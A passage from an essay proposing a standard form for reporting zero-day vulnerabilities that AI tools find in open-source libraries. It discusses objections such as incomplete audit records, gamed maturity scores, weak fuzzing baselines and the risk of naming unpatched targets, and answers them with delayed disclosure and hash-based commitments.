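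The form also changes the apparent cost per zero-day. The 14 found in Pellucid cost about $57 each in computing, but the 20 found across all twelve libraries cost $480 each. The second figure is a better guide for someone planning to search a similar set of libraries.

### Objections to the form

The history of earlier searches on the form will usually be incomplete, so "none known" is a more accurate entry than "none". Companies audit open-source code privately, and researchers who find nothing seldom write about it. Even successful searches can leave no record. Help Net Security reports that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE record.

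Omitting a past audit from the report usually makes a find look easier than it was, so the finder has a good reason to ask the maintainers about private audits. The baseline also helps because it tests the current code, regardless of who fixed earlier bugs.

People can also game these measures. A project could join OSS-Fuzz with a harness that tests almost nothing, and a company could pick projects with excellent scores and search their neglected code. Describing each component separately makes gaming harder than combining them into one maturity score. Companies could also choose a weak baseline. Schloegel and colleagues found that 20% of the papers they studied left out at least one relevant state-of-the-art fuzzer. An outside evaluator could choose the baseline, or companies could agree on a standard one and update it regularly. For shared test sets, Klees and colleagues suggest keeping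 one part fixed and changing another often, so that developers can't tune their tools to all of it.

More seriously, naming a target before its maintainers have fixed the flaws could expose its users. In October 2026, a security firm mistakenly published a video of its attack on unpatched PHP flaws after news of them had leaked. According to an account on Simon Willison's weblog, the video helped speed up the development of other working attacks. A project's name reveals much less than a video does, but a report that 11 unfixed flaws are in one small file reader would still show attackers where to point an AI tool.

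Delayed release solves part of this problem. The company in the example could immediately publish that it searched 12 libraries and found 3 bugs in well-searched code and 17 elsewhere, if the other six were also in little-searched code. It could then add the names as fixes come out. But maintainers have fixed only a small share of the bugs that AI companies report in bulk, so some names might stay secret for a long time.

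A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check later that the company hasn't changed its account. The company puts the completed form in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint. Outsiders can't work out the contents from it, and the random string stops them from testing guesses about which projects are on the list. When the company releases the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

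The company could commit separately to its list of targets before the search starts. If it searches ten projects and lists all ten in the same file, it can't later reveal only the best one. It could still cheat by running a secret search first, or by committing to several lists and opening only one. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the results in the file are true. An independent evaluator with access to the company's logs could check much of this without publishing the names.

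Finally, descriptions of maturity go out of date quickly, as curl's did, so each entry on the form needs a date and a version. The entry will then remain an accurate record of what people had searched by that date, even when it no longer describes the current code.

Later searchers could add to the same record instead of starting again. Maintainers are the obvious people to keep it, but many are already overwhelmed by reports. Searchers could save them some work by sending a completed entry after each scan, including scans that found nothing.
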